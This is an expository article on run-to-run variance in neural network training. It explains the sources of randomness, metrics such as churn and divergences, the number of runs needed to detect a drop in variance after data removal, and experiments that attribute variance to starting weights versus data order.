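# Training-run variance in neural networks: where it comes from, how to measure it, and whether removing data reduces it

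## Training the same network twice and where randomness enters

Training-run variance is the variation among neural networks produced by running one training procedure several times on the same data with the same settings. Training relies on random choices, such as the numbers a network starts from and the order of the training examples, so two runs almost never produce the same network. The networks usually get similar summary scores but often give different outputs for individual inputs. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier hundreds of times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Each model was about 90% accurate, but on average, two models disagreed about the label of 10.7% of the test images.

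Most researchers treat variation between training runs as a nuisance and average over it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead treat it as dependent on the training data, and suggest that removing chosen examples could make a model vary less from run to run. Testing that idea requires knowing what differs between two runs and what stays fixed.

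### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each class. Its behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers called weights, written $w$ below. A small image network may have a few hundred thousand weights, and a language model has billions.

Training is a search for weights $w$ that give good outputs on a dataset of $N$ examples. A loss $\ell_n(w)$ measures how badly the network does on example $n$. It is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability and close to zero when that probability is near 1. The gradient $\nabla \ell_n(w)$ gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so moving the weights a short way in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

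Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every small move would be slow, so programs use a batch, a subset of $B$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, repeats one step many times:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n \in S_t}\nabla \ell_n(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $g_t$ is the average gradient over its $B$ examples, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One pass through all $N$ examples is an epoch. Summers and Dinneen used 50,000 training images, batches of 512 and 500 epochs, or about 98 steps per epoch and 49,000 in total. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so an early difference affects every later step.

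### The points where chance enters

A typical run meets chance in the following order.

| Source | What varies | How often | Does a seed repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A random number for each weight | Once, before the first step | Yes |
| Shuffling | The order of the whole dataset | Usually every epoch, sometimes once a run | Yes |
| Batch membership | Which examples share a step; follows from the shuffled order | Every step | Yes |
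| Augmentation | A random alteration, such as a crop or a flip | Every time the program uses an example | Yes |
| Dropout | Which units of the network are switched off | Every step, separately for each example | Yes |
| Floating-point sums | The order in which parallel hardware adds numbers | Every time an affected operation runs | No |

Starting weights have to be random because units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses a common recipe that draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with 512 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0625. Some parameters, including the biases (offsets added to a layer's output), start at constants and contribute no randomness. A run that starts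 from an already trained network skips most of this random initialization but keeps all the other random draws.

Shuffling determines each example's position in the training order and which other examples share its batch, because the program draws one order for the dataset and cuts it into consecutive batches. Position matters because an example's gradient depends on the current weights, so the same photograph changes the network differently at step 10 than at step 9,000. The rest of the batch matters too, because each step follows the batch's average gradient. Many image networks also contain batch normalization, a layer that rescales each example's values by the mean and spread of its batch, which makes even a single example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch.

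Large language-model runs order their data in several stages. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built so that outsiders can recompute any training step. One random generator picks which source (web text, code, mathematics) supplies the next document, another shuffles the files within a source, and another shuffles the documents within a file. The paper also points out that with conventional data loaders, changing the number of processors changes the batches even if the seed stays the same.

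Augmentation uses random numbers more often than any other source of randomness in an image run, apart from dropout. Summers and Dinneen trained on 50,000 images for 500 epochs, so their program randomly cropped and flipped images 25 million times in each run. Dropout switches off a random selection of units during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. All the units are on at test time.

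The sources of randomness vary between training recipes. In the language-model runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the only randomness came from the starting weights and the data order. Diffusion image generators have an additional source, because their loss adds fresh random noise to the training images at every step.

Floating-point arithmetic can also make runs differ, even though it involves no random-number generator. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ evaluates to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ evaluates to 0.1. In another example, eight numbers that should sum to exactly zero gave 102 different totals when a program added them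 in shuffled orders. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores, and in some operations each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order varies from one execution to the next.

Most GPU operations add numbers in a fixed order, so their results are repeatable, contrary to the common belief that all GPU arithmetic is random. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times and got identical bits each time. The main exception in language models is the gradient computation of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the attention layers.

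Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, found that a single such operation is enough to make every run unique. They trained a small network 1,000 times on a graph of scientific citations, with identical inputs and one operation whose order of addition could vary. After ten epochs, all 1,000 sets of weights were different, though their losses were similar. With the deterministic version of that operation, the results were identical, but training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

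Errors in the last digits matter because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow and kept everything else the same. After three epochs, the altered model had 41.27% accuracy and the unaltered one had 30.85%. Both reached about 90% by the end of training, but they were still different models.

### A run as one draw from a distribution

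Let $\xi$ stand for all the chance events in a training run: the starting weights, every shuffle, every crop and every rounding order. The final weights are a function of the dataset $D$, the settings and $\xi$. Because $\xi$ is random, the training procedure defines a probability distribution over final models, and each run draws one model from it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write this distribution as $\mu_D$, with the dataset as a subscript because changing the data changes the distribution.

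Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, likewise defines a training configuration to include the dataset, the architecture, the optimizer and all other settings, so that only the random seed can change the outcome between runs. The seed is the number from which a program generates its pseudo-random choices.

The spread of results across seeds depends on the configuration and can differ a good deal between similar ones. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained 186 combinations of model and task with 100 seeds each. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network averaged 91.19% accuracy, and its best and worst seeds were 1.18 percentage points apart. The gap was 3.19 points for a 56-layer network of the same family and 1.03 points for a 110-layer one.

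Researchers can't directly inspect a distribution over millions of weights, so they measure a single number for each model, such as its accuracy or a class probability, and study how that number varies. How much variation they find depends on what they measure. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with all its seeds fixed, so that only the arithmetic of several GPUs varied. The weights typically ended up 5–6% of their norm (their length as a vector) apart, but the standard score for image quality hardly changed. In Summers and Dinneen's classifier, by contrast, arithmetic alone made pairs of models disagree on 10.5% of test images.

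An invented example shows what the distribution looks like for one input. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and four runs differ only in their seeds. A new photograph, absent from the training data, gets these cat probabilities:

| Run | Probability of "cat" | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | Cat |
| 2 | 0.77 | Cat |
| 3 | 0.46 | Dog |
| 4 | 0.90 | Cat |

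Run 3 falls on the other side of the decision threshold. All four models might still have the same overall accuracy, since photographs that only run 3 gets right can offset the ones it gets wrong. A developer who trained only once and got run 3 would see a low-confidence "dog", with no sign that most retrainings would produce "cat". The difference between 0.81 and 0.90 is also run-to-run variation, though it doesn't change the label.

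Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, with an average accuracy of 94.42%. One test image got the correct label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. For images like these, the label from a single run is weak evidence of what the training procedure usually produces.

### New seeds and new data

The four cat probabilities vary with the dataset held fixed. A different kind of variation appears if someone goes out and collects new training photographs from the same source. Suppose four runs on the new collection give 0.62, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.66. The average has dropped from about 0.74 to 0.63. The spread within each group of four is run-to-run variation, and movement of the true average between datasets is sampling variation. (With only four runs in each group, part of the apparent drop could be run-to-run noise as well.)

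For a measurement $m$, the two add up exactly when both the data and the seed are drawn afresh:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(m \mid D)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[m \mid D]\big)$$

Run-to-run variance is $\operatorname{Var}(m \mid D)$, the variance over seeds for one dataset. The formula averages this variance over possible datasets. The last term in the formula is the sampling variance, which measures how much the average over runs would vary from one dataset to another.

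Published figures on "variability" may cover only differences between runs on the same data, or may also include the effect of redrawing the training sample. Coakley and Gundersen kept the same training and test images in every run, so their ranges come from the seed alone. They contrast this with work by Turan and colleagues on older kinds of classifier, which also redrew the training sample. A study of data removal needs the run-to-run figure for both the full dataset and the dataset without the chosen examples.

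### What fixing a seed does

A fixed seed makes a program generate the same pseudo-random numbers each time, so that a run can be repeated. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, lists separate generators to seed in PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and the processes that load data. For an exact repeat, the user must also switch on deterministic algorithms to control the order of addition. In the warning-only mode of that setting, the fast attention routines print a warning but still run non-deterministic code. Coakley and Gundersen checked their set-up by training for one epoch with the same seed on different machines of their cluster and comparing the accuracies.

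Even then, results repeat only within one environment. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. They removed such differences by fixing the order of every sum and computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. Their training ran about five times slower than an optimized PyTorch version on the same machines.

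Making training reproducible does not narrow the distribution of results across runs. If the hypothetical cat classifier is always trained with the seed from run 3, it will return 0.46 for the photograph every time, but the other seeds will still give 0.81, 0.77 and 0.90. The developer can reproduce one result but has learned nothing about how typical it is. Changing the batch size or the type of GPU can also change the result, even with the same seed.

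Removing one photograph from the training data can rearrange the batches for the whole run, even with the same seed, because shuffling 49,999 examples gives a different permutation from shuffling 50,000. If the network's predicted probability of "cat" then moves from 0.46 to 0.80, either the missing photograph or the new order may have caused the change. Comparing one run before the removal with one after cannot distinguish these causes, so a removal experiment needs many seeds both with and without the photograph.

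## Measuring how far predictions spread across runs

Training a network with many seeds produces a table of predictions, with one row per run and one column per input. Measuring run-to-run variance from this table requires several choices, and it is safest to make them before seeing any results. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the query inputs, the inputs on which to compare the models. None of them may appear in the training data. A random sample supports claims about typical inputs, and a hand-picked set of hard cases does not.
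2. Choose a measurement, the number to read off each model for each query.
3. Train $R$ runs that differ only in seed. The data, the settings, the length of training and the rule for picking the final checkpoint stay the same.
4. Store every raw prediction. For 50 runs, 10,000 queries and ten classes this comes to 5 million numbers, or about 20 megabytes, and it allows other measurements later without retraining.
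5. Compute the spread across the $R$ runs separately for each query.
6. Only then average over queries, and keep the per-query figures.

Averaging over inputs has to come after measuring the spread across runs for each input, because differences between runs can cancel across inputs. Suppose run A gives two photographs cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and run B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both runs average 0.5, so the averages don't vary, although both predictions have flipped.

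Average error rates can hide disagreement between models in real data too. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) on the COMPAS criminal-justice dataset to predict whether people would reoffend. Average error rates were fairly close across racial groups, but the models split almost evenly between the two predictions for nearly a quarter of the people in the test set. Each model had its own resampled training set, so these figures include sampling variation as well as run-to-run variation.

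A further complication arises when one model can give different answers to the same query, as a language model does when it samples its words. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds, separates real differences between training seeds from the noise that appears when the same weights play the same map again. If a researcher averages $J$ repeats for each run, the variance observed between runs is

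$$\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{J}$$

Extra repeats on one training seed reduce the noise but give no new information about other seeds. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found that researchers overlook this when testing unlearning algorithms, which try to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it. Researchers often rerun the algorithm several times on a single trained model. Lanyon and colleagues used 75 training seeds with ten unlearning runs on each, and for most algorithms the training seed caused more of the variation than the unlearning seed did.

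### Choosing the measurement

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the first logit minus the second equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. Researchers can measure how much the predicted label, a probability, the logit difference or the loss varies across runs, but each of these omits some information.

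| Measurement | How to read it off | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The class with the highest score | Any change that doesn't cross the decision threshold: 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same answer |
| Probability | The probability of one chosen class | Changes near 0 and 1, and shifts among the other classes |
| Score gap | The difference between two classes' scores | Whether the change matters in practice: large movements may alter neither the label nor, visibly, the probability |
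| Loss | Minus the log of the correct class's probability | Which wrong class gained; it also requires a known correct answer |

Removing data can shrink the spread of the probability without changing the spread of the score gap, so it helps to report both. For small variations, the standard deviation of $p$ is about $p(1-p)$ times the standard deviation of the gap. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.10 when it averages 0.5, but only about 0.04 when it averages 0.9. A removal that raised the average from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore appear to make the model much more repeatable, even if the scores varied as much as before.

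Models that predict similar labels can also differ in their score gaps. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues trained 100 small networks on two CIFAR-10 classes and compared each with the average of the other 99. Two of the networks had similar accuracy and similar agreement with that average, but one made noticeably more uncertain predictions. However, the comparison uses each model's histogram of score gaps over the whole test set. The histogram would stay the same if two images swapped gaps, so it cannot replace a per-query spread.

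The choice of measure can change the apparent spread across runs by orders of magnitude. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, which counts the inputs whose predicted label is proven not to change under small alterations. The paper contrasts this with Picard's earlier finding of a 0.1% standard deviation in accuracy over 50 seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks and data also differed, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

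### Variance and disagreement on one query

Let $m_r$ be the measurement from run $r$ for one query, and $\bar m$ its average over the $R$ runs. The usual estimate of the run-to-run variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(m_r-\bar m)^2$$

For the invented cat photograph with probabilities 0.81, 0.77, 0.46 and 0.90, $s^2$ is 0.037 and the standard deviation is 0.19.

Labels have no natural numerical distance, so the useful quantity is how often two runs disagree. Suppose there are two classes and a run returns "dog" with probability $p$. Two independent runs disagree if one says "dog" and the other says "cat", which can happen in two orders, each with probability $p(1-p)$:

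$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If a share $p$ of runs label an input "dog" and the rest label it "cat", two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This expected disagreement is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ at $p = 0.3$ and peaks at 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. If "dog" counts as 1 and "cat" as 0, the variance of the label is $p(1-p)$, so expected disagreement is twice the variance. With more classes, expected disagreement is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of runs that predict class $k$.

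Putting the observed share of "dog" runs into the formula gives an answer that is slightly too low, because it allows a run to be paired with itself. Cooper and colleagues count distinct pairs. If $B_0$ of $B$ models return one class and $B_1$ return the other, the estimated disagreement is

$$\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Three runs predict "cat" for the cat photograph and one predicts "dog", so three of the six pairs of runs disagree and the estimate is 0.5. The uncorrected formula would give 0.375.

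### Churn and its relation to accuracy

Churn is the share of inputs on which two separately trained models predict different labels. For models $A$ and $B$ and $Q$ queries,

$$C(A,B)=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_A(q)\neq\hat y_B(q)\big]$$

where $\hat y_A(q)$ is model $A$'s label for query $q$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise. Averaging churn over all pairs of runs gives the same number as averaging the per-query disagreement over all queries.

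Two models' accuracies limit the churn between them but don't determine it. If the models give different labels, at least one is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It also can't be smaller than the difference between their accuracies. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. If the better model is right on every input the other gets right, plus another 1% of inputs, churn can be as low as 1%. If the models never err on the same input, churn is 10% + 9% = 19%.

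*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) measured where real models fall within these limits by training ten networks on each of five image datasets. The upper limit below is twice the average error rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Error rate | Churn | Upper limit on churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
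| ImageNet | 76.0% | 24.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 53.5% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 61.0% | 39.0% | 27.0% | 78.1% |

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, cites a rule of thumb that the expected disagreement (churn) between independently trained models roughly equals their error rate. The rule closely matches results on the two CIFAR datasets, but churn on ImageNet and iNaturalist is much lower than it predicts. Churn should therefore be measured directly rather than estimated from error rates.

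Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that class probabilities change substantially between runs, which suggests that churn doesn't come entirely from near-ties, where a tiny change in probability flips the label. They used a softer version of churn that divides each model's class probabilities by that model's largest one and takes half the total absolute difference between the two models. On ImageNet it was 35%, compared with 15% for ordinary churn. They also proved that two models can disagree on an input only if the total absolute difference between their class probabilities exceeds the smaller of their two margins. A model's margin is the gap between its top two probabilities.

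With more than two runs, some researchers report ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two of the models disagree. Ambiguity grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 5% chance of returning the less common label for an input, at least two runs will disagree 40% of the time with ten runs and 92% of the time with 50. Ambiguity figures are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of runs, whereas the expected value of average pairwise churn doesn't depend on the number of runs.

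### Distances between distributions

Divergences compare the full set of class probabilities that two models give for one query. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For class probabilities $P=(P_1,\dots,P_K)$ from one model and $Q=(Q_1,\dots,Q_K)$ from another,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It is zero when the models agree exactly. For the cat photograph, runs 1 and 2 (0.81 and 0.77) have a divergence of 0.005, and runs 3 and 4 (0.46 and 0.90) have one of 0.60. Swapping the models changes the latter to 0.44, and for this reason Bhojanapalli and colleagues add the two directions together. KL divergence becomes infinite if one model gives zero probability to a class that the other considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

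$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two runs' predictions never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Averaging this or another divergence over pairs of runs measures how far their predictions spread on a query. Language models need this kind of measure because they return probabilities over a whole vocabulary.

Wasserstein distance answers a different question: how far the distribution over runs moves when the training data change. Take $R$ measurements of one query from models trained on the full dataset and $R$ from models trained on a reduced one, and sort each group from smallest to largest. With $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ as the sorted values,

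$$W_1=\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\big|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big|,\qquad W_2=\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\big(x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big)^2}$$

$W_1$ is also the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use $W_2$, along with the changes in mean and variance, to measure a training example's effect.

A large Wasserstein distance can come from a shift in the average or a change in spread in either direction, so it doesn't show that the spread has narrowed. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, $W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Sampling error also inflates the distance, so two groups of runs on identical data will almost never have a distance of exactly zero. Splitting the full-data runs into two random halves and measuring the distance between them shows how much comes from chance, provided the comparison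 between datasets uses groups of the same size as those halves.

### How many runs a study needs

An estimated variance is much less certain than an estimated mean. If a measurement is roughly normal with true variance $\sigma^2$, then $(R-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean $R-1$ and variance $2(R-1)$, so the standard error of $s^2$, as a fraction of the true variance, is

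$$\frac{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}{R-1}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{R-1}}$$

The standard error of the variance estimate is 47% of the true variance with 10 runs, 20% with 50 and 10% with 200. Based on the chi-square distribution, the 95% interval for the true variance is 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate with 10 runs, and 0.70 to 1.55 times with 50.

Variance estimates from very few runs are extremely imprecise. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. Even after pooling the methods, the upper end of the 95% interval for the variance was about 150 times the lower end. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports standard deviations in a language model's loss of 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 under three seeding schemes, with five runs for each. A standard deviation estimated from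 five runs has a relative standard error of about 35%, so these differences are too small to rank the schemes.

A removal experiment compares two variances, $s_1^2$ from the full dataset and $s_2^2$ from the reduced one. Their ratio is easiest to handle as a logarithm, because the standard error of $\ln s^2$ is approximately the relative standard error of $s^2$. With $R$ independent runs in each group, the two error variances add:

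$$\mathrm{SE}\left(\ln\frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{R-1}+\frac{2}{R-1}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{R-1}}$$

If the removal halves the variance, the log ratio is $\ln 0.5=-0.693$. For this to lie two standard errors from zero,

$$0.693=\frac{4}{\sqrt{R-1}},\qquad R-1=\left(\frac{4}{0.693}\right)^2\approx 33$$

which means about 34 runs per group. A 20% drop has a log ratio of $-0.223$ and needs about 320 runs per group.

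These run counts are minimums, because when the true effect is exactly two standard errors from zero, the estimate will be smaller than that about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, the true effect should be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That takes around 66 runs per group if the variance halves and 630 if it drops by 20%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 models per dataset in their main comparisons. With that many models, one query's variance has to fall by about 43% for the drop to be two standard errors from zero.

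Adding queries takes little compute but doesn't replace training more models, because all the queries share the same trained models and their errors may be correlated. Testing more queries also produces more false positives. Among 1,000 queries whose variance hasn't changed, about 50 will show a significant change at the 5% level by chance, so researchers who pick out the largest drop should confirm it with new runs.

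### Two-peaked and heavy-tailed outputs

The formulas above assume a normal distribution, and real outputs often depart from it. Knopov and Shvai analysed a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in seed. Most had similar accuracies, but a minority did much worse, the worst by 8 percentage points relative to the median. A statistic called excess kurtosis, written $\kappa$, measures how much of the variance comes from such extreme values. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 5.4 for this collection. The relative standard error of $s^2$ becomes

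$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{R-1}+\frac{\kappa}{R}}$$

Outputs have two peaks when some runs give one answer and the rest give another. If the peaks are narrow and the smaller one holds a share $p$ of the runs, $\kappa=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-6$. An even split gives $\kappa=-2$, so the variance is easier to estimate than for a normal distribution. When the smaller peak holds less than about 21% of the runs, $\kappa$ is positive and the variance is harder to estimate than for a normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes that both groups have the same shape and applies the two-standard-error criterion.

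| Shape of the distribution over runs | $\kappa$ | Relative error of $s^2$ at 10 runs | At 50 runs | At 200 runs | Runs per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 47% | 20% | 10% | 34 |
| As heavy-tailed as the CIFAR-10 collection | 5.4 | 87% | 39% | 19% | 124 |
| Two narrow peaks, split 95 to 5 | 15.1 | 131% | 58% | 29% | 285 |

A small pilot study often misses the rare bad runs. In the CIFAR-10 collection, 60% of ten-run pilots included none of the worst 5% of seeds. Knopov and Shvai used pilots of five runs per method to plan experiments testing whether two methods have equal average accuracy, and two-thirds of the pilots led to plans with too few runs. Planning with the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot variance, instead of the variance estimate itself, raised the success rate from 66% to the intended 80% in one of the two settings they tried. It also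 raised the average number of runs from 34 to 50.

A bootstrap over runs does not assume normality. The researcher draws $R$ runs with replacement from each group, recomputes the log variance ratio, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Each drawn run must keep its predictions for all queries together, since they come from the same model. The method suits skewed or two-peaked outputs. It also suits churn, which has no simple standard-error formula because each run appears in many pairs. For the share of runs that return a given label, standard methods for proportions are enough, though Lanyon and colleagues advise a Wilson interval when the share is near 0 or 1.

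Resampling only the test inputs while keeping the trained models fixed is a serious mistake. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai where seeds caused most of the variation, nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true difference between two methods' averages only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Resampling the runs as well raised this to 84% with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight. Estimating a variance takes more runs than estimating an average, so a few dozen per group is a more sensible minimum for a data-removal study. Even then, a bootstrap can only reuse the runs it has. If a second peak holds 5% of the distribution, 30 runs will miss it about one time in five, and the interval will then be too narrow.

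## Finding which source of randomness is responsible

After measuring how far predictions spread across runs, researchers usually want to know which random choice causes the spread. If the starting weights caused most of it, for example, a developer could remove most of it by starting every run from the same weights. But experiments show that in many networks, each source of randomness produces almost the full spread by itself.

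### Varying one source at a time

The basic experiment needs a separate seed for each source of randomness. Summers and Dinneen held every seed but one constant, trained $R$ models, each with a different value of the remaining seed, and measured the spread. To test the effect of the starting weights, they fixed the shuffling seed at 1, switched on deterministic arithmetic, and trained 100 models with starting-weight seeds 1 to 100.

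Giving each source of randomness its own seed doesn't always isolate its effect. In Jordan's set-up, a fixed augmentation seed fixes the set of altered images, and changing the data-order seed changes only the order in which they appear. In a simpler program, one generator may draw the crops as the images arrive, so a new order also gives each image new crops. An experiment on data order would then measure the combined effect of order and augmentation.

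The values held constant also matter, because one set of starting weights may be more sensitive to data order than another. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore repeated each comparison with five sets of starting weights and five data orders.

### Crossing two sources

A fully crossed experiment trains every combination of, say, $I$ sets of starting weights and $J$ data orders. It can detect something that one-at-a-time experiments miss, which is that the effect of one source may depend on the value of another. In this invented example, two sets of weights and two orders give four models, which label one photograph as follows:

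| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | Cat | Dog |
| Weights 2 | Dog | Cat |

Changing either the initial weights or the order of the training data, while holding the other fixed, flips the predicted label. Either source alone produces the full variation, so the variation can't be attributed to just one of them.

To put numbers on this, write the measurement from weights $i$ and order $j$ as

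$$m_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the average effect of the weights, $b_j$ is the average effect of the order, and the interaction $c_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to the combination. If these effects have variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$, the three experiments measure, on average:

| What varies | Variance across runs |
|---|---|
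| Starting weights only | $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2$ |
| Data order only | $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$ |
| Both | $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$ |

Both single-source experiments include the interaction, so their variances add up to more than the total whenever $\sigma_c^2$ is above zero. The excess is an estimate of $\sigma_c^2$. A full grid gives a direct estimate:

$$\hat\sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{(I-1)(J-1)}\sum_{i,j}\big(m_{ij}-\bar m_{i\cdot}-\bar m_{\cdot j}+\bar m\big)^2$$

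Here $\bar m_{i\cdot}$ is the average over all orders for weights $i$, $\bar m_{\cdot j}$ is the average over all weights for order $j$, and $\bar m$ is the average of the whole grid. The variance of the $I$ row averages, minus $\hat\sigma_c^2/J$, estimates $\sigma_a^2$.

A 10-by-10 grid takes 100 runs but contains only ten sets of starting weights, so its estimate of $\sigma_a^2$ is at least as imprecise as a variance estimated from ten runs. Hardware noise also ends up in $\hat\sigma_c^2$, unless the researcher measures it by training some combinations twice.

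### The disputed ranking of sources

Published experiments disagree about which source matters most. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that starting weights mattered more than data order. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, with five runs per condition, on CPUs and GPUs. They fixed the data order by storing the whole sequence of batches, which also fixed the augmentation.

| Held the same across runs | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
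|---|---|---|
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| Starting weights | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

With nothing held the same, churn on the CPU was 7.96%. Fixing the order removed only 0.1 points of that churn, while fixing the starting weights removed 2.2 points, over a quarter. The two sources interact strongly. If their effects were additive, fixing both would remove 2.3 points of churn, but on the CPU it removed all of it.

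*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) also gives starting weights a large role. It compared networks trained from different starting weights with networks taken from a single run, either as checkpoints or by sampling weights near its final ones. Networks from different starts had weight vectors nearly at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed far more than those of networks from a single run. The experiment can't rank starting weights against data order, because it included no runs that shared starting weights and differed only in data order.

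Other studies found that starting weights and data order affect performance about equally. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found this for test performance, using 200 seeds per source on five tasks, including image classification, text classification and predicting how small protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) cites Dodge and colleagues (2020) as reaching the same conclusion about performance on new data. In Summers and Dinneen's main experiment, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for shuffling, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for low-level arithmetic.

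*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a more recent measurement from a language model with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens (word pieces). The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Squaring these gives variances of 6.7, 5.8 and 5.2, in units of $10^{-5}$. The two single-source variances add up to 11.0, or 1.6 times the variance with both seeds varied. Taken at face value, the crossed formulas would assign 23% of the total variance to starting weights, 14% to data order and 63% to their interaction.

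Five runs per condition are too few to support those percentages. The excess over additivity is about half a standard error, so this experiment alone can't rule out that the variances are additive. Even if the true values were 0.0076 and 0.0072, separating them by two standard errors would take about 1,430 runs per condition.

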